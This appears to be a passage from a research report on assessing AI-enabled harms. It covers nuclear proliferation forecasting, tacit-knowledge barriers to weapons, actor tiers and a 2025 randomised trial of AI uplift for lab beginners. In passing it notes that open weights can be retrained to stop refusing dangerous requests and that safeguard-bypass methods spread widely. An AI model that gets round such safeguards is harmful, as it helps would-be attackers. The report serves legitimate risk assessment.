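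Averaging obscures a large change. The table uses figures from the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*. The third and fourth rows are calculated from the first two.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of proliferation that were correct | 44% of 32 | 84% of 51 |
| Predictions of no proliferation that were correct | 64% of 11 | 88% of 105 |
| All predictions that were correct | 49% | 87% |
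| Share correct if analysts had always predicted "no" | 58% | 64% |

In the 1950s, the analysts would have done better by predicting no proliferation anywhere. By the 1960s, their forecasts were much more accurate than that simple rule. Their expressions of certainty also became more reliable. Events that their wording implied were certain happened 43 percent of the time in 1957–58 and 94 percent of the time in 1960–66.

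The improvement was greatest for the countries on a 1958 list of intelligence targets. Miller measured it with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. For the target countries, the analysts' average fell from 0.520 in the 1950s, when they were often confident and wrong, to 0.065 in the 1960s.

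Miller attributes the estimates' improved accuracy to learning from early mistakes, and tests several other explanations in the online appendix. The Corona spy satellites don't explain the improvement. They arrived in 1959, just before it, but concentrated on countries such as China, India and Israel, while the biggest gains were in estimates of American allies. New staff don't explain it either. Accuracy rose from 56 percent in 1958 to 92 percent in 1960, but of the 13 people on the board that supervised the estimates in 1957, 8 were still there in 1958 and 8 in 1960. A 1974 estimate was still 89 percent correct.

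The figures leave out 54 assessments, about a fifth of the total, that relied on words such as "might" or "possibly", because nobody can mark those right or wrong. They were slightly more common in the 1950s, so the improvement in accuracy did not come from hedging. But a policymaker who received one of them learned less than the accuracy rate implies.

Analysts wrongly predicted at least twice in the 1950s that each of seven countries would seek nuclear weapons: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. Sweden did explore building one. All seven had strong industries and good scientists. Researchers have attributed American overprediction in general to a focus on capabilities, and this list fits that explanation well. The forecasts also encouraged the United States to strengthen its non-proliferation policy, which may have prevented some of what the analysts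 predicted.

### Underestimating the programmes that were real

Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, compared how well American, British, East German and West German intelligence tracked foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War. American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, and East and West German estimates about half the time. When agencies were wrong, they usually underestimated how advanced a programme was. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates.

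The exaggerated claims about Iraq in 2003 were an exception, though a damaging one. American and British intelligence had watched A. Q. Khan's purchases from early in his career and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Agencies did worse on large, complex programmes and on those that relied heavily on imports. They did better where international inspectors were present, even if the inspectors saw only the declared plants. Formal diplomatic commitments helped too, because analysts could study which restrictions a government refused to accept.

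Some of these results should worry anyone who relies on measures of capability. The programmes that matter most are often large and secretive and use a lot of imported equipment, so errors will be most common in measuring the programmes where mistakes do the most harm.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues tested academic forecasters over a longer period in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, using predictions that they had collected in 1988 and 1997 and could finally score in 2022. Each time, participants estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. One of the 21 was a single entry for terrorist and other non-state groups.

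India and Pakistan declared their nuclear weapons with tests in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Two of these three states appeared in both rounds, so 5 of the 42 outcomes in the 25-year forecasts were positive (12 percent). South Africa counted as no change because it never declared its secret weapons with a test.

The table leaves out forecasts of exactly 50 percent. Its second and last rows follow from the published counts.

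| | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts on the right side of 50% | 96.2% | 94.3% |
| Share correct if always predicting "no" | 92.0% | 93.8% |
| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% |
| Positive outcomes given less than 50% | 26% | 59% |

The experts missed far fewer of the states that went nuclear than the well-educated generalists did, and they raised fewer false alarms. The generalists barely did better than always predicting that a state would not go nuclear. Experts had no advantage on a separate set of questions about borders and secession, so greater intelligence or effort alone doesn't explain the nuclear result. Averaging several people's forecasts also improved accuracy, most of all for 25-year forecasts.

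Both groups still overestimated the risk of proliferation on average, but the experts did so less. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the experts to exaggerate more, because a frightening forecast makes the experts' own field look important.

The study was small. Only 4 of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 classified themselves as experts. All the positive outcomes came from three countries, two of which were obvious candidates. The scale had steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3 percent had to write zero, and 65 percent of all judgements were zeros. The researchers present the results as a reason to run better studies, which seems right.

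### How analysts can overestimate and underestimate at once

Analysts overpredicted the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated real programmes, yet showed forecasting skill over 25 years. These findings are compatible because they concern different groups of countries and different questions.

Progress towards a bomb can only be overestimated in a country with no weapons programme, while most possible errors about a country close to a bomb are underestimates. Capable countries without a programme greatly outnumber those near a bomb, so small overestimates for many countries can add up to more than large underestimates for a few.

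Suppose that 2 of 20 capable countries will build nuclear weapons. An analyst gives each of those two a 60 percent chance of doing so and each of the other 18 a 20 percent chance. The forecasts add up to 4.8 new nuclear states, so the analyst has overpredicted proliferation. The analyst has also underestimated the chances of the two countries that will build weapons, but has correctly ranked both above the other 18.

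The dates also matter, because the worst overpredictions in Miller's data come from 1957–58, while Bollfrass's ten-to-one ratio covers the period since the 1960s. Miller also studied judgements about what governments intended, whereas the underestimates in Bollfrass's data concern how far their programmes had got. Governments may not have settled their intentions, but their progress is a matter of fact, and they usually mislead foreign analysts about it by hiding plants.

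Analysts raise false alarms about countries like Canada when they treat capability as a sign of intent, and countries like Pakistan surprise them when they miss part of a country's capability. Better data on plants would reduce these surprises but could lead to more false alarms.

### Did latency predict fewer military disputes?

Latency might predict events other than building a bomb. For example, being able to build one quickly might make a state either less or more likely to be attacked.

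Fuhrmann and Tkach tested this with data on pairs of states from 1945 to 2000. For each pair and year, they asked whether one state had started a militarised dispute with the other. Such disputes range from threats and shows of force to fighting. They took an existing statistical model of nuclear weapons and conflict and added a variable for whether each state had a working enrichment or reprocessing plant. States with nuclear weapons did not count as latent.

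Disputes were nearly 40 percent less likely when the target was a latent state, with the other variables held at their averages. This association remained after the model included active weapons programmes. Latent states also appeared 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the model included weapons programmes.

The authors called the results far from definitive and did not claim to have shown cause and effect. Latent states differ from other states in many ways, and a regression can adjust only for measured differences. Their definition also counts a laboratory the same as an industrial plant, although the two should have very different effects if the threat of a quick bomb deters attackers.

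In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of a later book, Fuhrmann describes three ways latent nuclear capability could deter an attack. A state can threaten to build a bomb if attacked, threaten to build and use one in delayed retaliation, or leave an enemy unsure whether it already has one. Before the ground war against Iraq in February 1991, the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might have a nuclear device, but the coalition attacked anyway. Iraq had in fact begun a crash programme that aimed to build a bomb by that April.

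Fuhrmann argues that latency can make a state safer but can also cause instability. Deterrence requires both a credible threat and a credible promise not to carry it out if the enemy holds back. That promise is particularly hard to make when the threat is to build a bomb. If the enemy thinks the state will build one whatever happens, waiting only gives the state time to finish.

### What the attacks on Iran show

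Iran is the recent case that is hardest to reconcile with the claim that latency deters. Its large enrichment programme did not prevent the American attacks of 2025 and 2026, and probably helped to provoke them, since the targets included the plants that gave Iran its latent capability.

Attacks on latent states do not refute the claim that latency lowers the average risk of attack. A state whose risk is 40 percent lower can still be attacked, as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had already shown. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state without latency has a 1 percent chance of a serious attack each year, and that latency, if it works, cuts this to 0.6 percent. An attack on a latent state is then evidence against the claim, because it is only 0.6 times as likely if latency works as it is if latency does nothing. But each year without an attack is slight evidence for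 the claim, and about 127 such years would offset one attack. Ten latent states would together accumulate that many in about thirteen years.

The two attacks also came less than a year apart in the same dispute, so they are not two fully independent pieces of evidence. And if latency reduces ordinary border clashes but increases attacks on nuclear plants, a count that combines the two could still fall.

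The attacks are stronger evidence against the simpler idea that getting closer to a bomb always makes a state safer. They fit Fuhrmann's warning about promises. Iran could say that it would build a weapon only if attacked, but that could not deter a government that expected Iran to build one anyway, or that thought it could destroy the plants first. The danger to a state may therefore rise and then fall as its latency grows, peaking when it is close enough to a bomb to alarm its enemies but not close enough to retaliate. A yes-or-no measure of latency cannot detect this pattern.

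Iran is also an unfinished test of the forecasts about who builds weapons. In 2022, Tetlock and his coauthors asked colleagues which alternative histories of the previous 25 years had been reasonably plausible, and an Iranian bomb was the only one that qualified. When they rescored the old forecasts as though it had happened, the experts' lead over the other forecasters grew slightly. So far, Iran has been a long-running false positive for any rule that equates enrichment with a bomb. The strikes may have strengthened its motives for building one, and if it does, they may explain the decision better than the earlier capability that made the weapon possible.

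### Where capability measures earn their place

Capability measures are most useful for ruling states out. Of the 69 countries that Fuhrmann and Tkach searched, 38 had never had an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and none of those built a weapon. An intelligence agency with limited staff can safely give such countries less attention for a few years, provided it keeps checking for new plants. Tetlock and colleagues similarly cut some 200 states to about 20 candidates, using capacity and evidence of past and present weapons programmes. The forecasters then had the harder task of using their judgement to distinguish between candidates such as Pakistan and Sweden.

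Nothing in the record supports using a capability score to predict which capable governments will try to build nuclear weapons. That decision depends on threats, alliances, domestic politics and how other governments respond, and even models that include those factors predict it poorly. A capability measure can still be used to forecast what would happen if a government decided to go ahead. This conditional forecast shouldn't be judged by how many capable states built weapons, because most of them never tried.

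The accessibility of an AI-enabled harm is a conditional forecast of the same kind. If a harm ranks as easy and nobody commits it, the ranking may be wrong, people may not want to commit it, or someone may have stopped them. The nuclear record is more encouraging about ruling out actors who lack something the harm requires. A state without an enrichment plant needs years to build one, so an analyst can safely rule it out for a while. But a person who lacks only knowledge or software skill might get it from the next AI model, so an analyst who has ruled that person out would need to check again with each major release.

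## Money, skill and organisation as barriers for different actors

Nuclear latency research deals almost entirely with states. Individuals, criminal gangs and terrorist groups also need money, skilled people and an organisation that can use both, and most of them are short of at least one. AI mainly supplies skill, so how much it helps an actor depends on whether skill is what the actor lacks.

### Why some innovations spread and others don't

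In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz bases adoption-capacity theory on two barriers to acquiring and using a new weapon, money and organisation. An adopter needs enough money to buy or build the technology, and it must be able to change its recruiting, training or operations as the technology requires. An actor that has the money may still be unable to reorganise. Horowitz applies the theory to aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, battleship fleets and suicide terrorism.

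Three of those cases fit into a simple grid. The rifle is an added example.

| | Little organisational change | A lot of organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Almost anyone can adopt it (a standard rifle) | Flexible groups can adopt it, even poor ones (suicide bombing) |
| **Expensive** | Rich states can adopt it, even with rigid armed forces (nuclear weapons) | Very few can adopt it (aircraft carriers) |

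An aircraft carrier is very expensive, and a navy that buys one must also train pilots and deck crews and rebuild its fleet around aircraft. A nuclear weapon is very expensive too, but an air force that already drops bombs can carry one without changing much. Suicide bombing costs little, but a group has to find recruits willing to die and win over members who have always fought another way.

The position of nuclear weapons in Horowitz's grid is compatible with Hymans's finding that bad management ruined many nuclear projects, because Horowitz is concerned with the forces that use a weapon and Hymans with the project that builds it. In a small criminal group, however, the same people often build the weapon and use it.

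Actors can also get around a barrier. A state may rely on an ally's nuclear weapons instead of building its own, and a criminal with no technical staff may rent a ready-made attack tool. An analyst who looked only at how hard the tool was to build would badly underestimate how many people could use it.

Cost is fairly easy to measure, but organisational flexibility is not. In his study of suicide bombing, Horowitz used a terrorist group's age as the indicator, on the theory that organisations become more rigid as they get older. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly review forum, argue that age doesn't fit the management research the theory draws on, and that size would be a better measure. A small group that is thirty years old would count as rigid by age but flexible by size. A flexible group may also have no use for suicide bombing, so its failure to adopt the method is weak evidence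 that it couldn't.

### Tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons

Money can buy equipment and documents, but much of the skill in a weapons programme exists only in people. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into words. An AI model trained on text might supply knowledge that nobody had bothered to write down, but it would struggle with any that cannot be put into words.

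MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original learning.

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi take their historical evidence from states that tried to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet physicists were excellent and had Stalin's full support, but they needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although several British scientists had worked on the original. American designers told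 Mackenzie and Spinardi in interviews that computer programs of up to a million lines had not removed the need for human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers.

The copying times are weaker evidence than they look. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, which took a massive effort in the war-damaged Soviet Union. If producing the plutonium was the slowest step, the bomb would have taken about as long even with perfect instructions. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

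An American experiment in the 1960s supports the opposite view, at least for design. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a credible weapon using only unclassified information. They succeeded, but they did not have to build it. A good design supplies very little of what a state needs to make a weapon. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a partial list, which includes fissile material, processing plants, several kinds of specialist and institutions able to manage a large construction project.

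### Why biology may depend more on practice

In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied the former American and Soviet programmes and found that gathering the right information and experts did not guarantee success, which also depended on intangible factors. She disputes the common belief that biological weapons are easy to make because, unlike nuclear weapons, they require no enrichment plant.

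Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book of the same name draws on interviews with former American and Soviet scientists, archives and records of other state and terrorist programmes. She finds that these programmes were slow and expensive and rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent. Part of her explanation is that living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so experience matters more than it would with a stable material.

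The other part is organisation. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, a review of the book, Adalja (2015) says that poor organisation and management caused trouble for even the most adept programmes, and that the book documents this for both the Soviet Union and Iraq. Secrecy probably makes the problem worse, because people pass on tacit skills by working side by side and a secret programme limits who may work with whom. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a separate case study of a Soviet production site in Kazakhstan, similarly concludes that money, recipes, equipment and buildings were not enough for a militarily useful weapon.

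These findings apply best to programmes like the ones Adalja studied, in which armies wanted reliable weapons in large quantities. A terrorist may settle for something much cruder. Adalja also stresses that she is claiming only that large-scale production is more likely in some settings than in others, not that it is impossible.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had more money and scientific training than almost any other terrorist group. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built its own production facilities. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

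The cult repeatedly attempted biological attacks between 1990 and 1993. Most went unnoticed outside the cult, and they appear to have harmed no one. By contrast, its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Fox News' *Study*.

Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy Secretary who led the study, attributed the difference between the cult's chemical and biological programmes partly to skill. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he says that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". The cult's leading biologist had trained on viruses and lacked that experience with bacteria.

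Bleek describes the biological failure as overdetermined, meaning that any of several problems would have been enough to cause it. The cult probably never had a dangerous organism. If it had, it would probably have struggled to produce and spread the organism, and its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it. Solving one of these problems would have made little difference to the chance of success, because the others would have remained.

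Organisation was another weakness. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara. When police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. The cult also released one product even though it had shown no effect in animal tests. Rosenau (2001) argues in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that a paranoid and fantasy-prone group may be the type least suited to work that needs sound scientific judgement.

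But organisation can't be the whole explanation for the biological programme's failure, because the chemical programme had the same leader, paranoia and sources of money. Comparing the two programmes gives better evidence for the importance of skill than the biological failure alone would. Still, both programmes belonged to one very strange cult, and its persistence is a reason for caution, because it kept trying after years of failure and eventually found a method that killed people.

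An AI system might have corrected many of the cult's technical mistakes, but it is much less clear that Asahara's followers would have listened, since they ignored their own test results. A better-run group with the same resources would probably gain more from the same advice.

### The case against a strong tacit-knowledge barrier

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that belief in tacit knowledge has created a false sense of security. They state in the preprint that safety assessments are wrong to assume that developing biological weapons requires such knowledge.

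Part of their argument is historical. A Norwegian terrorist carried out the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive, which suggests that a determined person can learn practical skills without a teacher. They use this case and past efforts to document laboratory work on viruses to identify elements of success in technical projects that a language model can put into words.

Brent and McKelvey then questioned three models from 2024 about a difficult virology procedure, and all three gave accurate instructions. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

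The evidence for that conclusion has two gaps. The historical example is from chemistry, where Danzig also thought a recipe could be enough. The model test measured the quality of the advice, not whether a beginner could act on it, and people who think tacit knowledge is necessary would expect a beginner to fail even with correct advice.

Still, the paper is right that knowledge is sometimes called "tacit" only because nobody has explained it yet. An experienced scientist who looks at a failed experiment and suggests what went wrong is using knowledge that may never have appeared in a textbook, but the suggestion can be written in a sentence. An assessment by Harvard's Belfer Center makes a similar point, that language models can help with troubleshooting and replace some knowledge that people once gained over decades. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the claim that they can give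 good advice is stronger now than when Brent and McKelvey made it.

An earlier review by Hooker and colleagues at the AI company Cohere was much more sceptical. They found that studies of AI and biological risk were often speculative or methodologically weak, and that the literature did not indicate an immediate risk from the models of the time. That reassurance is out of date, but their requirement for a clear account of how AI would cause the harm, and a sound way to test it, still applies.

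The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Brent and McKelvey worry about motivated individuals, and their evidence concerns what a model can teach. It barely addresses the management problems that account for much of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, which is based on large programmes. They still disagree about whether a person or small team with good advice can learn the practical steps quickly enough to achieve a modest goal.

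### What evidence would settle it

A useful experiment would give beginners a complete but harmless laboratory project. Some would have an AI system and others only ordinary tools, and experienced scientists would attempt the same project for comparison. The two views predict different results:

- If tacit knowledge is a strong barrier, beginners should often fail even when the model's advice is correct, and more practice should help them more than a better model does.
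- If it is a weak barrier, beginners with AI should approach the experienced scientists within a few attempts, and most of their failures should follow from advice that was wrong or missing.

The reason for each failure therefore matters as much as the success rate. Suppose 10 percent of beginners succeed. If the other 90 percent failed because they followed bad advice, the next model might remove most of the barrier, but if they failed because they followed good advice badly, the next model might change very little. Researchers have begun to run trials of AI assistance, which the next section covers.

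Ordinary science could also provide evidence of whether AI is replacing tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that even experienced scientists sometimes cannot reproduce a procedure without face-to-face teaching or long trial and error. If AI is replacing this knowledge, laboratories should increasingly be able to adopt one another's methods without sending anyone to learn them.

Neither kind of evidence would reveal much about organisation. A trial lasting a few weeks doesn't reproduce frightened subordinates, police raids or arguments over money, and its volunteers have no reason to lie about their progress. AI might weaken this barrier by letting one person do work that used to need a team, since a lone attacker has no subordinates to manage or accomplices who might inform the police.

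### How analysts divide actors into tiers

RAND sorts attackers who want to steal from AI companies into five "operational capacity" levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) takes these levels from a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights. AI developers use fewer and looser tiers. For example, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has one threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds and another for well-resourced teams.

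| Tier | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: amateur | 1, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Level 2: lone professional | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Level 3: crime syndicate or insider | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| Level 4: leading state-backed group | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
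| Level 5: top-priority state operation | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |
| Anthropic: basic background | Individuals or groups with, for example, undergraduate science degrees | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic: well-resourced team | A team with support from recent PhDs from top programmes | Not stated | Millions of dollars |

The budget rises tenfold between some of RAND's levels and a hundredfold between others. The levels also describe operations rather than actors. A leading cyber power can run a level 4 operation more than 100 times a year, but even the most capable states can run only a handful at level 5. A state's tier for a particular harm therefore depends on how much the state cares about causing that harm.

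Level 3 groups professional gangs with disgruntled employees, who have far less money but already have access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the two cost about the same to defend against. The grouping is sensible for a company planning its security, but someone analysing accessibility should separate them because an AI system would help them in different ways.

Anthropic's well-resourced team, with its millions of dollars, falls between RAND's levels 3 and 4. Anthropic's lower tier can't be placed on the RAND scale because it specifies education but not money or time, so it includes both a science graduate with $500 and a free weekend and one with $500,000 and a free year. According to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, OpenAI used a similar category in June 2025, when it expected its next models to give meaningful help to "novice actors".

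Developers also change their tiers. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for "moderately resourced state programs", according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). The threshold in the current policy instead depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Someone comparing risk assessments from the two years could mistake a change in the tier for a change in the danger.

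The current threshold measures uplift against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and this fixed baseline is worth copying. If analysts compared each model only with the one before, many small improvements could add up to a large uplift without any single release appearing important.

Grouping actors into tiers is useful because the same AI system can help some tiers much more than others. In the invented example below, each figure is an actor's chance of getting past a barrier, given that it has already got past the barriers listed above it.

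| | Individual | Small group | Well-funded organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Skill without AI | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Skill with AI | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Organisation | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| **Success without AI** | **0.018** | **0.084** | **0.400** |
| **Success with AI** | **0.108** | **0.196** | **0.450** |

The individual's chance rises sixfold, the largest relative gain. The small group gains the most in absolute terms, at 11 percentage points, compared with 9 for the individual and 5 for the organisation. Better advice does little for the organisation because it was already skilled, and half of its attempts that get past the skill barrier still fail through bad management. Policymakers could focus on different actors depending on whether a report gave them only the ratio or only the difference.

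Even a detailed tier can be misleading about a particular group. Aum Shinrikyo's money and qualifications would have put it close to Anthropic's upper tier, yet its biological programme failed. Success can depend just as much on the target. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated several attack methods as feasible even for level 1, mainly because these methods exploit defenders' mistakes, such as exposed passwords.

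### When the tool can be copied

An AI developer pays once to train a model, and further copies of its weights cost almost nothing, whereas every navy has to pay for its own aircraft carrier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that anyone who obtains the weights of a leading model can run and adapt it immediately, with no further research. A stolen training technique, by contrast, can be used only by someone with enough computing power, data and engineers, although a thief without them could sell it.

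Pakistan took years to turn stolen centrifuge plans into working machines. Those plans were like the technique for training an AI model. Stolen model weights are more like a finished plant that the thief can duplicate. Running them still requires suitable hardware, but an attacker can often rent it.

Copying also lets people use a stolen model without having the skill to steal it. A theft might take a level 4 operation, but if the thieves leak the weights, level 1 actors can have them the next day. Anthropic's recommendations partly reflect this. The company calls for precautions against opportunistic theft of models that could help basic users with known weapons, and suggests security roughly at the fourth of RAND's five levels for models that could replace scarce specialists.

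The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so nobody has to steal them. The developer of a closed model can check who its users are, block dangerous requests and close accounts. Once the weights are public, a developer can't reliably do any of these things or take the model back, and users can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

Suppose a closed model would raise a lone actor's chance of success from 2 to 10 percent, but only one in ten lone actors can get past its safeguards. The average chance across all lone actors would then be 2.8 percent. If the developer released the weights and every lone actor could run the model, the average would rise to 10 percent, even though the model had not become any more capable.

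A person who passes a developer's checks can sell the use of an account to people who wouldn't pass, but the developer can close the account if it notices. A method of getting round safeguards is harder to contain, because one skilled person can find it and thousands of others can use it. For any step that people can copy, the analyst should therefore consider the most skilled person willing to share it, not the typical member of the tier. The typical member is still the right guide for practical laboratory skill, which doesn't spread this way.

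Falling costs eventually weaken the barrier even without leaks. For language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate, training that costs $64 million today would cost $1 million in four years, even if the price of computing power stayed the same. The cost would fall from well above RAND's level 4 budget to its level 3 budget. The attacker would still need data and engineers, so looking only at the budget would overstate how much the barrier had weakened.

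In adoption-capacity terms, an AI tool that can be copied is a cheap innovation that needs little reorganisation. The harm it enables falls into the same category only if the other steps are also cheap and easy. That may be true of some frauds, but not of a biological attack, which requires materials and practical skill that nobody can download.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends delaying broad access to capabilities that favour attackers while strengthening the use of AI for defence. A delay of a few months could help in cybersecurity, where defenders can use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get an equivalent one. It would help less against a harm whose defences take years to build.

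## Measuring how far AI lowers a barrier

In the largest laboratory trial of AI uplift, beginners with AI were no more likely to complete the work than beginners with only the internet. But AI models outscore most experts on written questions about similar work. A ranking of AI-enabled harms could therefore differ greatly depending on which kind of evidence it used.

### Ratios, differences and whole projects

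Studies often report uplift as a ratio, the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, as well as the difference between the two. Analysts need both measures because the same result can be very large as a ratio and very small as a difference.

Suppose a project has four steps and an AI system helps only with planning. The invented figures below show an actor's chance of completing each step after completing the earlier ones.

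| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 10% | 50% | 5 | 40 points |
| Getting materials | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Practical work | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Final stage | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| **Whole project** | **0.05%** | **0.25%** | **5** | **0.2 points** |

AI makes the whole project five times as likely to succeed, but 399 attempts in 400 still fail. The 40-point gain in planning, taken alone, might give the impression that the project had become easy. The fivefold increase still matters if many people try, since 10,000 attempts would now produce 25 successes instead of 5.

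Even the fivefold gain is probably too high, because it assumes that the people AI gets past the planning step are as good at the remaining steps as those who could have planned the project themselves. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people get past planning without AI, and half of those finish, making 10 successes. With AI, 100 get past planning, but only 5 percent of the extra 80 finish. That adds 4 successes, so a fivefold uplift in planning produces a 1.4-fold uplift for the whole project.

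Forecasters seem to expect something similar. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Another reason for the ratio to shrink is that people who never needed AI's help can also cause an outbreak.

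Ratios also depend heavily on the starting point. If people already complete a step 60 percent of the time, their success rate can rise at most 1.67-fold, while a step that goes from 0.1 to 1 percent improves tenfold and remains very hard. A study that reports only the ratio omits the chance of success with AI, which is the most important number for ranking accessibility.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

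The strongest biological evidence comes from a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

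The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked all the AI tools they knew of. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. Nobody received a protocol or any technical instruction, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

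| | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 14 points |
| Grew cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 17 points |

Only the difference among regular attenders was statistically significant. The main result rests on nine people, four with AI and five without, so it is far less precise than "no uplift" suggests. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

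Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The work was much harder for beginners than the team or outside forecasters expected. The team calculates that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. The researchers chose the combined analysis after the fact, so it calls for caution, but the pattern is consistent enough to suggest a small real benefit. The trial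 is also fairly good evidence that models of that date did not provide a very large benefit.

Growing cells depends on tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, so Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, for which the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but their requests were correct about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

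In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. They conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice, so part of what held novices back in 2025 may already be gone. How large a part is unknown, and only repeating the trial with current models would settle it.

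*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that novices are the wrong people to test, because uplift to experts matters more for the worst risks and will come first. This is a good reason to run trials with experienced biologists as well, but novices still matter because they are by far the larger group. An analyst can infer very little about any other actor tier from a result for undergraduates.

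### Written tests

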